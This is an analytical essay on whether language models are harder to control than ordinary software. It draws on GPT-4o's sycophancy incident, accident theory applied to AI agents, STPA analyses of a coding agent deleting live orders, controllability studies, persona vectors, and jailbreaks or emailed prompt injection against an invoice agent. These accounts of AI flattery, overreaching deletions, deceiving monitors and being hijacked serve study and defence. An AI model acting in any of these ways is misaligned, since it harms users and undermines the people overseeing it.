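Suppose a company pays time and a half beyond 40 hours a week. An employee on $20 an hour works 44 hours and should get 40 × 20 + 4 × 30 = $920, but her payslip shows $880. The programmer reads the payroll program's overtime code and finds that overtime starts at 45 hours. He changes 45 to 40 and runs the tests. Forty-four hours now gives $920, and 38 hours still gives $760. He then runs last year's timesheets through both versions to find everyone the company underpaid and how much it owes them. Zuckerman, who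 learned to program more than forty years ago, describes much the same routine. You imagine what the computer will do, find that it did something else, and examine your logic until you find the faulty instructions.

In April 2025 OpenAI had to correct a different sort of error in GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. After an update, the model flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and fed users' anger. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a Bloomberg report in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

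OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophancy problem. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, is short and attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback from users. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May, with more detail and less certainty about the cause. Simon Willison (2025), who had found the first rather thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug".

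The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it individually. One change added a new reward signal, a score that post-training uses to favour some answers over others, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how such an addition can tip the balance. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

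- candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

When *w* is 0.1, the candid answer scores higher than the flattering one, 0.77 to 0.63. When *w* is 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The scores are equal when *w* is one third. Training can therefore start to favour flattery even if nobody wants it to and the main signal stays the same.

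OpenAI believes something of this kind happened. In its early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and each change "may have played a part". Memory seemed to make the flattery worse in some cases. The company never named a single cause equivalent to the 45 in the payroll program.

The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI ran the model through its standard sets of questions, then gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old version. Users seemed to like the new version, but this was weaker evidence than it might appear, because the trial partly relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that had helped to distort the update.

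No test before release measured flattery, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while and Bowman's survey had listed it as a known problem two years earlier. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI weighed their unease against favorable metrics and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

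The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The payroll programmer changed one number and kept everything else, whereas OpenAI withdrew the whole update, including any parts that worked. The programmer could also calculate what the company owed each employee. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and nobody could list which replies were too flattering, or by how much, because no rule sets the right amount of praise.

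### Whether the break came earlier

Much of this was already true of simpler machine learning systems, such as those that rank products or filter messages. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google draw on their experience with such systems and point out that engineers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the behaviour they want in ordinary program logic. Engineers were therefore building useful classifiers without a specification before large language models existed.

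Sculley and colleagues found no separable parts either. Their rule is "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and it applies even to improvements. For example, a model might learn to predict delivery times from distance readings that are 10 per cent too high. Training compensates by learning too few minutes per kilometre, so the predictions are right until somebody corrects the readings, after which every prediction is about 9 per cent too low. They also describe teams that train a second model to correct the first for a slightly different problem, and a third to correct the second, until improving any one of them makes the whole system worse. They would have recognised the case of a release that combines several individually good changes and turns out badly.

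The history that Bommasani and colleagues give supports the same objection. From the 1990s, programs learned from examples how to do a task. From about 2010, they also learned which features of an image or a sentence to use, a job experts had previously done by hand. Foundation models then picked up abilities that nobody had trained them for, such as doing a new task from a description. At each stage, training took over something that engineers used to do, and Bommasani and colleagues write that foundation models are not technologically new. Written software was not always as tidy as the payroll example, either. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

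This objection seems right about specifications and modules. If being trained rather than written marks a break, the break came with classifiers such as spam filters, before language models.

Those who think language models differ in kind can reply that trained systems can now do much more. A spam filter has no written definition of spam, but it has one task and two possible answers. An engineer can take 10,000 new messages, have people label them, and count the filter's mistakes. The labelled messages are a rough substitute for the missing specification. Nobody can assemble such a collection for a model that will also draft contracts and comfort the bereaved. OpenAI had plenty of test sets but none for flattery. It also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so the product's uses had changed while it was on sale.

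The other change is that language models can take actions. In 2023 Bowman expected companies to deploy them as agents, and he argued that these agents would increasingly meet unfamiliar situations that their own actions had created. For example, an agent that reorganises a company's files must then work with an arrangement that no tester has seen. Older systems had similar feedback loops. Sculley and colleagues describe models that influence the data they later learn from, which they say makes behaviour hard to predict before release. But those loops run through retraining, which may happen rarely, while an agent's loop runs many times in an afternoon.

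A 2026 forum post, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes the strongest claim of this sort, that every earlier technology complemented human thought and AI emulates it. This is too strong, since the steam governor took over a small part of an operator's judgement and Deep Blue played against Kasparov rather than helping him. The post argues more convincingly that a sharp break is still possible even though most past predictions of one failed, and that a slow change can still produce something categorically different. Generality and the ability to act both developed gradually, but together they have made counting mistakes on labelled examples a much poorer guide for engineers than it used to be.

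### Putting the old model back

The flattery episode is also good evidence for the view that language models are one more step in system complexity. OpenAI undid the damage to its product within five days of starting the release, without knowing which change was responsible, because it had kept the old parameters. Of the four conditions of control, it had a goal in the Model Spec and a strong means of acting. It could also observe the problem, though late and partly through complaints from annoyed customers. Its model of the system was poor, but this time that did not matter much. The remedies it promised were ordinary quality control: a test for flattery, a trial with volunteers, and a rule that bad behaviour can block a release even when the metrics are good.

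But people can withdraw a faulty model only if they notice the fault. Excessive praise is easy to notice. Bowman describes a less visible fault, in which models more often endorse common misconceptions when the user seems less educated. The users who get these wrong answers are the least likely to notice them and press thumbs-down.

To roll back a model, a company also has to be running it. OpenAI could switch everyone back to an earlier version of GPT-4o because ChatGPT runs on computers it controls, but Mistral cannot do this for copies of Mistral Large 4 that people have already downloaded. If the model was running as an agent, restoring an earlier version does not recover files that the newer one deleted.

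## The case that the danger lies in the surrounding system

Whether the company can recover those files depends on whether it kept a backup, not on the model. Researchers who study accidents in power stations, aircraft and hospitals tend to start from facts like this. They think the danger of a language model depends mostly on its connections (what it can change, how quickly, and who finds out) and less on whether it is a new kind of machine.

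Charles Perrow thought that some systems will have accidents however hard their designers and operators try to prevent them. But Nancy Leveson thinks that most accidents come from missing or badly designed controls, which engineers can look for in advance.

### Three Mile Island and Perrow's chart

Perrow built his theory on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but valves on their pipes were still closed after earlier maintenance. Pressure in the reactor rose until a relief valve opened. The valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the control panel showed it as shut. Pockets of steam made the reactor seem to hold plenty of water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, as they had been trained to do, which made matters worse. Over half the core melted.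 According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on Perrow's theory, all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

The entry lists four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

Perrow attributed the accident to two properties of the plant, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw. Its signs include feedback loops, single parts that serve several others, and operators who must infer what is happening from indirect readings. Tight coupling is a lack of slack that lets a failure spread before anyone can step in. In a tightly coupled process, the steps come in a fixed order, nobody can pause them, and there are few spares beyond those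 the designers provided. A system can have either property without the other, so Perrow made them the two axes of a chart.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, welfare agencies |

A dam is tightly coupled, but when it cracks everyone understands what is happening, even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a colleague can cover for a sick lecturer and a dean can reverse a bad decision next term. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, people face failures that they do not understand and have no time to work out.

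Perrow argues that engineers cannot eliminate these accidents. Anything can fail, including procedures and people, so engineers add alarms and backups for the failures they foresee. But failures also combine. A plant with 100 possible small faults has 4,950 possible pairs of faults and about 3.9 million possible sets of four. Most of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can examine them all, and a safeguard that works against one fault may mislead the operators when three others occur at the same time. Perrow calls the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are common.

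Reorganising the staff does not solve the problem either. Tight coupling requires quick orders from the few people who can see the state of the whole plant, but complexity requires operators on the spot who are free to investigate, and an organisation can hardly do both at once. Perrow's advice for systems that could kill hundreds of people in a single accident was to abandon them, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

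The theory is hard to test because specialists disagree about which accidents fit it. The encyclopedia entry excludes Chernobyl on the grounds that people there made large, avoidable mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) says Chernobyl unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) also attributes it to interactions between components that worked as their designers had imagined. Since experts still disagree about Chernobyl after forty years, the chart is probably more useful for deciding where to look for trouble than for predicting accidents.

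### Language models on the chart

Bianchi and colleagues placed the AI of early 2023 on the complex side of the chart but low on coupling, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected coupling to tighten as companies connected models to one another and to other machines.

They also thought that AI had become more complex on the inside, and used translation as an example. Older translation programs worked in stages. One stage labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, another found equivalents in the second language, and another gave them the right endings. Developers checked the output of each stage, so they could catch a mistake before it reached the next. A single neural network now does the whole job without these checkpoints. Kroll and colleagues point out that a large model packs a vast array of components and human decisions into what may look like one simple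 part.

Bianchi and colleagues described AI systems as highly specialised and unable to take on tasks nobody had designed them for, but people now give one model almost any task that involves text. Many models now also run as agents, so an output can take effect before anyone reads it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue of risks for auditors, gives the example of an agent with permission to delete things that interprets an instruction too broadly.

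"AI" is therefore too broad a category to place at a single point on the chart. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment needs to describe the interactions in it. Three common arrangements fall at different points on the chart.

A chatbot belongs at the bottom right of the chart, near the university. Nobody can follow its internal workings, but its answer only appears on a screen, and the system has slack because the reader can ignore the answer, ask again or look elsewhere. When GPT-4o began flattering its users, OpenAI had a few days to notice and restore the old version. This placement is wrong for a user who does whatever the chatbot suggests, because then nobody checks a bad answer before acting on it.

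A coding agent with write access shows several of Perrow's signs of complexity. It works on files it has already changed, and it gets information about the program's state only from test results and error messages. If it edits code that many programs share, it can break programs it has never opened. Its coupling depends on how the company sets it up. If the agent works on a separate copy and an engineer decides what to merge, there is plenty of slack, because version control keeps every earlier version. If its changes go straight to a live database, there is very little slack. A company can switch between these arrangements in an afternoon. Nuclear plant operators can't loosen the coupling of their system this way, because the fuel keeps producing heat after they shut the reactor down.

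A system of many agents that share resources belongs at the top right. Suppose three agents use the same disk. It fills up, so the first agent deletes some temporary files. The second needed those files, so it recreates them, which fills the disk again. The third agent's tests keep failing for lack of space, so it reruns them, which produces more files. Each agent is behaving sensibly, but together they halt the work.

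An engineer would struggle to find the cause quickly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that no single record in these systems shows everything that happened, and that agents can act faster than people can meaningfully review. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) adds that when agents are very similar and trust one another, they may go along with other agents' harmful actions, which lets bad behaviour spread quickly.

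*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or cascading failures. It also reports that Hammond and colleagues (2025) identified seven risk factors for systems of several agents. One anonymous respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, suspected that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents. The reasoning is plausible, but a list of possible failures does not show how often they occur.

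Companies can at least loosen the coupling. For a car that takes spoken commands through a language model, Bianchi and colleagues suggest a screen where the user confirms each operation. But this pause takes time, and Perrow observed that industrial companies accept tight coupling because it is cheaper.

### Leveson's alternative

In Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), an accident happens when controls fail to keep a system within safe limits. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) explains that earlier approaches concentrated on human error, broken components or safety culture. STAMP also covers accidents in which every component works, because the controls may still be inadequate.

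This makes the Three Mile Island accident look less inevitable. A sensor on the relief valve itself would have shown the operators that it was open. An analyst who asked how the operators would know the valve's position could have noticed that this sensor was missing without foreseeing the other three failures. Perrow might answer that a plant has thousands of such gaps and that people can see which ones mattered only after an accident.

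Leveson's method for finding the gaps in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe it in four steps:

1. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who controls what and what feedback each controller gets.
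3. For every control action, they ask how it could be unsafe.
4. They work out why each unsafe action might happen.

An online shop might let a coding agent edit its software and its live database of orders. The shop wants to avoid permanently losing customers' orders. It is in a dangerous state when the agent is deleting real orders that nobody can restore.

A coding agent and the people who oversee it form a system with three controllers, roughly as described in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026). A safety team sets the agent's permissions, can stop it, and gets feedback from logs and alerts. An engineer gives the agent tasks and approves its plans, relying on the agent's own summary and on test results. The agent, which the other two control, is itself a controller because it changes the code and the database and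 sees the output of its commands.

Suppose the engineer asks the agent to clear out old test orders. In STPA, any action can be unsafe in four ways, and the table applies these to the agent's deletions and to the safety team's power to stop the agent.

| How the action is unsafe | The agent deletes test orders | The safety team stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The warehouse ships goods to made-up customers | The agent goes on deleting real orders |
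| Taken when it should not be | The agent deletes a real order that resembles a test | A correct update stops halfway, leaving orders without addresses |
| Taken at the wrong time | The agent deletes orders before the nightly backup | The stop comes after the orders have gone |
| Lasts too long or too short a time | The agent carries on past the last test order | The agent restarts before anyone has corrected its instructions |

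The late stop shows what the fourth step adds. Carlucci and colleagues give two general reasons for it: the warning reaches the team late, or the team sees the problem but company procedure delays its decision. No component has broken in either case. Suppose the agent deletes 200 orders a minute, alerts arrive every 30 minutes, and the team needs 10 minutes to get permission to stop it. The shop can lose 8,000 orders before the agent stops, or 2,200 if alerts arrive every minute. If the database refuses more than 50 deletions an hour without a second person's approval, the shop loses at most 50 orders in those 40 minutes, provided the limit doesn't reset during that time.

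### What STPA finds and misses

Barrett and colleagues used STPA to make a table of ways people can lose control of a system that contains AI. They tried it on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to watch for bomb threats in chats. Many of the causes they list lie with the people in charge. Managers may know they should switch a system off but depend on it too much to do so. They may relax a rule after a quiet period, taking luck as proof that the rule was unnecessary. Or they may underestimate what a model can do and give it safeguards designed for a weaker one.

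The study covered only one simple loop, in which people control a process that includes an AI system. It left out systems with several agents and systems that improve themselves, and the researchers know of no method guaranteed to find every hazard. The omission of multi-agent systems is a serious gap in the reply to Perrow, because his theory predicts the most trouble in groups of interacting agents.

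Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to study a coding agent inside a generic AI company, combining STPA with two related methods. In these documents, they found someone with the authority to expand the use of a model before its audit, but nobody with the authority to cut that use back. The company might have such a person without saying so publicly.

They also found that safeguards can weaken during ordinary work. Exceptions to the agent's permissions accumulate. Code written by the agent fills the codebase and becomes the standard for testing and reviewing its next contribution. Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and end up checking whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

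Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to show that any of these candidate problems happens, so they declined to rank them by likelihood. They also accept that other analysts would draw a different control structure. The method that produced the findings about gradual weakening assumes that everyone is doing their best, which would not be true of an agent that deliberately evaded its monitors.

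STPA can include such an agent, and Barrett and colleagues list deception among the reasons a controller might misunderstand a system. But listing deception as a possibility does not show whether the agent is deceiving anyone. Researchers have to study the model itself to find out, so studying the surrounding system is not enough.

### When safeguards add to the problem

Safeguards are also parts of the system. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in America's nuclear defences, argued that backups and safety devices may do more harm than good. In a recent software example, recounted by Kroll and colleagues, a faulty update to a popular security tool stopped computers around the world that the tool was meant to protect, and disrupted transport and financial markets.

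AI developers often use a second language model to check the first, and safety analysts have begun to do something similar. STPA is tedious, so some analysts have a language model draft parts of it. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to suggest how unsafe actions might arise and another to group the suggestions. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues built a tool for drafting STPA and then applied STPA to it. The hazards they found included unlogged model calls, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis.

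One of their problems fits Perrow's warning closely. The tool can give several models the same task and compare their answers, so that an engineer need not rely on a single model. At first it compared labels, so it reported total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. Tetteh and colleagues replaced this check with one that compares the words in each item, but it still misses many matches between differently worded items. Another technique found a match rate 43 to 61 percentage points higher.

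They derived eight rules for such tools from their analysis, including a log of every call and a block on sending out reports with errors. They then had models run STPA on a description of the tool. Two strong models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, together covered all eight rules, while a weaker pair covered three. On conventional machines such as an infusion pump, one model listed 45 unsafe actions per machine and another listed 183. An analyst who picks the wrong model may therefore get a tidy report with large gaps.

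The evidence that the tool is useful is weaker. A program measured coverage mostly by looking for keywords, no safety engineers scored the results independently, and an earlier finding disappeared when Tetteh and colleagues repeated the experiment under fixed settings. The eight rules also add new parts to the system. For example, an engineer can override the block on faulty reports by typing a reason, and one facing a deadline will probably do so.

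A second check can still help. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that when a person and an AI system both look for hazards, the pair fails only if both miss the same one. Suppose the AI misses 20 per cent of hazards and the person, working alone, misses 10 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 2 per cent (0.2 × 0.1).

However, the person may become less careful once the AI has checked the work. If the person misses a share *h* of the hazards the AI missed, together they miss 0.2*h* of all hazards. If *h* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, they miss 10 per cent, as many as the person missed alone, and above 0.5 they miss more. A company that adds a check therefore needs to keep it independent, perhaps by having reviewers read the code before the agent's explanation.

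### Organisations that rarely fail

High-reliability theory is based on organisations that run complex, dangerous systems with very few accidents. Its supporters attribute this record to training, learning from experience, and attention to safety at every level. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe reduced the approach to five principles, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lists as preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience and deference to expertise. In the online shop, preoccupation with failure would mean that if an engineer catches the agent about to delete real orders, the engineer reports it even though nothing was lost, and somebody then changes the agent's permissions.

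Kroll and colleagues go further and call it a misconception that disasters arise from unforeseeable interactions. They say people usually knew about the hazards beforehand, but their organisations failed to act. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. Even at Three Mile Island, three of the four failures had happened before.

Perrow has a reasonable answer to this last example, which is that people had seen the separate failures but not the combination. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. *Accidents, Normal* points out that investigators who find two suspicious conditions at a plant after an accident do not then check the plants that had both conditions but no accident. When Sagan applied both theories to America's nuclear defences, high-reliability theory did worse. Training was often ineffective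 there, and the organisations frequently failed to learn from accidents because their own interests got in the way.

Some researchers want to build the principles into the agents. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes borrowing from how safety-critical organisations work, and *The Six Sigma Agent* treats a vote among several model outputs as deference to expertise. This comparison seems weak if the votes come from copies of one model. A pilot defers to a mechanic because the mechanic knows things the pilot does not, whereas the copies all have the same training. Kroll and colleagues also warn that engineers cannot install a safety culture the way they install an operating system.

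The most practical precedent for this view is site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology companies use to keep their services running. Its main tool is the error budget. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up those minutes, the team holds back new features. Executives can usually overrule the team, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. The budget helps because executives accept the limit before they know which launch it will delay. A company could set a similar budget for unauthorised actions by its agents, though it would first have to detect those actions, which is much harder than detecting an outage.

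## The case that language models are unusually easy to steer

A company that suspects its agent of taking unauthorised actions can copy the agent, give the copy a fake database and a tempting instruction, and repeat the test a thousand times from exactly the same starting point. It can also record every number in the model as it runs, change some of them and try again. An employer cannot test a clerk this way. Some researchers conclude that a system's complexity is separate from how hard it is to control, and that a model with a trillion parameters may be easier to steer than an office of forty people.

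### A complex system that can be rerun

In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) accept that language models are complex, meaning their overall behaviour is hard to predict from the workings of their parts. But they think a language model is far easier to study than a brain, because it is completely simulable. A language model is already a computation, so running it again reproduces all of it, whereas a computer simulation of an economy leaves most of the economy out.

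Researchers can save the model's entire state at every step. They know exactly how each state produces the next, and they can alter a copy without affecting the original. Fast hardware introduces small random differences between runs, but researchers can remove these if they accept slower runs.

Suppose a housing office seems to refuse more applicants with foreign surnames. If a language model makes the decisions, an investigator can submit one file 1,000 times, change only the surname, and submit it 1,000 times more. If the model refuses 120 times with one surname and 180 times with the other, the surname almost certainly made the difference, because chance would produce so large a gap less than once in 1,000 such tests. She can't test a human official this way, because the official would remember the first decision when deciding the same case again.

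Holtzman and colleagues also claim that observers do not disturb a language model by measuring it. The model gives the same probabilities for the same input, whoever is asking, whereas Clever Hans, a horse famous for answering questions, was reacting to his audience. They warn, however, that experimenters can give away their expectations in the wording of the input.

None of this explains the model's behaviour. Holtzman and colleagues say that even if every company published its models, researchers would struggle to explain how ChatGPT writes a short story, partly because nobody can explain how a person does it. Of the four conditions of control, simulability improves observation and the means of acting much more than anyone's model of the system.

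Most of the advantages also require access to the parameters. An outsider who uses a model through a company's website cannot save its state, and the company may correct a behaviour between tests without announcing it. This was a severe limit in 2023, when Holtzman and colleagues estimated that open models were a year or two behind the best. Open models as large as Mistral Large 4 have since eased this limit.

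### "AI is easy to control"

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" uses similar facts to argue that the risk of human extinction from AI is about 1 per cent. In a passage quoted in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023), they compare training a model with raising a child. Parents can only influence a child from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told. If parents could observe and modify everything in a child's brain, an algorithm could calculate which changes would produce the behaviour they wanted. Developers can do this with a neural network, using gradient descent. They can also choose everything the model reads and reset it after each experiment, so that it can't adapt to them.

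Belrose and Pope call such models "white boxes", and much of the argument that followed was about that phrase. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, objected that having a model's parameters is far from understanding them. He also expected that what researchers learned from studying the parameters would help make models more capable before it helped make them safe. Pope answered that he had been talking about training, which can calculate a useful change to every parameter even if the person running it doesn't understand how the model works.

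Byrnes was tired of the phrase and suggested that everyone stop using it. He thought both sides could agree that developers can see and adjust every parameter, and that it might take decades to explain why a model wrote "apple" and not "banana".

Pope is right that people can steer a machine they do not understand. But gradient descent adjusts a model to improve whatever score its developers choose, even a bad one. When OpenAI added thumbs-up ratings to the score for GPT-4o, training still optimized it effectively, but the change helped make the model sycophantic. Precise control over parameters therefore does little to help developers who have specified the wrong goal.

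Belrose and Pope also argue that training would remove a secret plan to harm people, because the parts of the network that held the plan could improve its score by doing something else. This now seems too confident. Researchers have since observed some deception in leading models, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, so training evidently does not reliably remove it.

### What a prompt can reach

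*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work combining control theory and language models, describes three ways to steer a model. People can change its input, edit its parameters, or alter its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text. Changing the input is the most common method and takes the fewest resources, and researchers have formalized it using control theory.

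Control engineers call an output reachable if some input can make a machine produce it from its current state. For a language model, the state is the text already in the context and the input is a prompt. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines the reachable set R(*x*) as every output that some prompt can make the model produce when the context already contains the text *x*. The model is controllable in the strict sense only if R(*x*) contains every possible output for every *x*.

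Nobody can test every text, so they also define a weaker property. A model is *k*–ε controllable on a set of examples if, for at least a share 1 − ε of them, some prompt of at most *k* tokens produces the desired output.

They tested three models, the largest with 40 billion parameters, on short passages from Wikipedia. For each passage, they chose a target token and used a search program to look for up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token. For the passage "The capital of France is", the target might be "Paris" or an unrelated word such as "cheese".

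The search succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time when the target was the actual next token in Wikipedia text, so ε was below 0.03. It succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time when the target was one of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely. When targets were drawn evenly from the model's full ranking of tokens, the success rate fell to 46 per cent on one of the smaller models. Even so, a prompt of four tokens or fewer could sometimes make one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

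These rates are minimums, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. They also measure control over a single token from models that are now old and small, while a company wants to control whole contracts or long series of actions.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for one self-attention layer, the part of the network where tokens affect one another. The existing text pulls the layer's output in some direction, and *d* is the part of that pull that leads away from the desired output. A prompt of *k* tokens can cancel at most *k*γ of *d*, where γ depends on the layer's parameters, the existing text and the permitted size of the numbers that represent each prompt token. If *d* > *k*γ, no prompt of *k* tokens can produce the desired output. For example, if *d* is 12 and γ is 2, five tokens cannot be enough, though six might be.

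Other things being equal, γ in the formula gets smaller as the existing text gets longer. This is consistent with agents drifting from their original task as their context fills up, but a theorem about one layer cannot show that the decrease in γ causes the drift.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies dialogue and properties of a whole reply, such as its length or formality. According to the paper, users tend to assume that a result can be reached from every starting point. They also tend to assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that the result matches the request (for example, that a request for 200 words will produce about 200 words).

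The method requires no knowledge of the model's internals. A researcher draws inputs at random, measures the replies and records which values appear. Suppose a formality score runs from 0 to 1 in ten bands. A band that appears with probability *p* on each try has probability (1 − *p*)^*m* of never appearing in *m* tries, so the chance of missing any such band is at most 10(1 − *p*)^*m*. With *p* at 5 per cent, 104 tries bring this chance below 5 per cent. The researcher then repeats the process from many opening prompts and keeps only the bands reachable from all of them.

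Cheng and colleagues used this method and found that models were seldom controllable, even on simple tasks. They call controllability "surprisingly fragile", and the results varied widely across models and tasks.

The two studies are compatible. Bhargava and colleagues searched for the best possible prompt, even if it was meaningless, while Cheng and colleagues sampled from a set of inputs. A search program may be able to steer a model that responds poorly to ordinary requests. But language models are supposed to be appealing because people can tell them what to do in plain words, and the 2026 result from Cheng and colleagues is more relevant to that claim and less encouraging.

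### Character as a handle

Developers write a prompt of this kind to get one reply. They would rather set something that also works in situations nobody has tested, and a model's character can do this to some extent. Suppose a company tells its invoice agent to act as a scrupulous bookkeeper. The phrase contains no rule about a supplier who suddenly wants payment in cash, but the model's training text describes many careful bookkeepers and how they handle such requests. If the model stays in character, "scrupulous bookkeeper" is a coarse description of the kind that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell discuss, because a few words predict behaviour in thousands of cases.

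In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that some traits correspond to directions in a model's activations. They worked with two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and focused on malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up.

To locate flattery in a model's activations, Chen and colleagues had a separate language model write instructions to flatter, instructions not to flatter, and questions that might tempt a model to flatter. The model under study answered the questions under both kinds of instruction. The researchers then averaged its activations over the flattering answers and subtracted the average over the candid ones. The result is the persona vector. If a model had only two activations, and these averaged (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for candid ones, the vector would be (2, 0), meaning that only the first activation tracks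 flattery.

The vector can help predict how strongly an answer will show the trait. Chen and colleagues measured how far the activations lay along it just before the model began to answer, and high values tended to precede answers with more of the trait. The predictions were most reliable when the prompt openly encouraged the trait and less reliable for subtle differences.

The vector can also be used to change how strongly the model shows the trait. At each step of an answer, a program replaces the activations *h* with *h* − α*v*, where *v* is the vector and α sets the strength of the change. A larger α removed more of the trait but also lowered the model's score on a broad test of knowledge, presumably because the same activations carry other information. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it brought the trait out.

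Chen and colleagues preserved more of a model's ability by adding the flattery vector while they trained it on data that tended to make it flatter people. The vector already supplied the flattery, so training changed the parameters less in that direction. After they removed the vector, the model flattered people less than it would have otherwise. They could also use the vectors to identify, before training, examples likely to shift a trait.

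Each vector covers only a trait that someone has already named. OpenAI might have caught GPT-4o's flattery with a gauge like this, but only if someone had decided to look for it. Nobody at OpenAI tested for flattery before the release. A model's character can also change more than its developers intend. Training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

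### Who does the steering

A company needs a prompt that produces the reply it wants. It also needs replies it cannot tolerate to be impossible to get with any prompt, or at least any that people are likely to use. Evidence that the first need is met tends to suggest that the second is not. For all but the shortest prompts, Bhargava and colleagues used a search algorithm that its inventors had used to write jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

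Sampling ordinary conversations also doesn't rule out bad replies. *GenCtrl* by design ignores results rarer than the chosen *p*, which is sensible when measuring formality but unsafe when a rare result could be dangerous. In the example with ten bands, a researcher would need about 53,000 tries instead of 104 to catch a result that occurs once in 10,000 tries, and a popular chatbot would still produce rarer results every day.

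Belrose and Pope answer that a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling an AI. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the comments on Byrnes's essay that he did not really understand this. Another commenter explained that a person has to carry out the jailbreak, so people are still in control of the model. This is true, but they may not be the people who are supposed to control it. If a customer can talk an invoice agent into paying him, the company has lost control of the agent, however obedient it is. If the agent reads its email, a stranger without an account may be able to do the same by sending it a message.

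The company can guard against this by filtering what enters the context and by limiting payments and permissions, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Those limits work no matter who wrote the prompt. A developer has fewer options once people have downloaded its model, because anyone with the parameters can retrain the model or add the vector for malice instead of subtracting it. Holtzman and colleagues want open models because researchers need the parameters, but an open model gives everyone else the same means of steering it.

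### The copy and the agent at work

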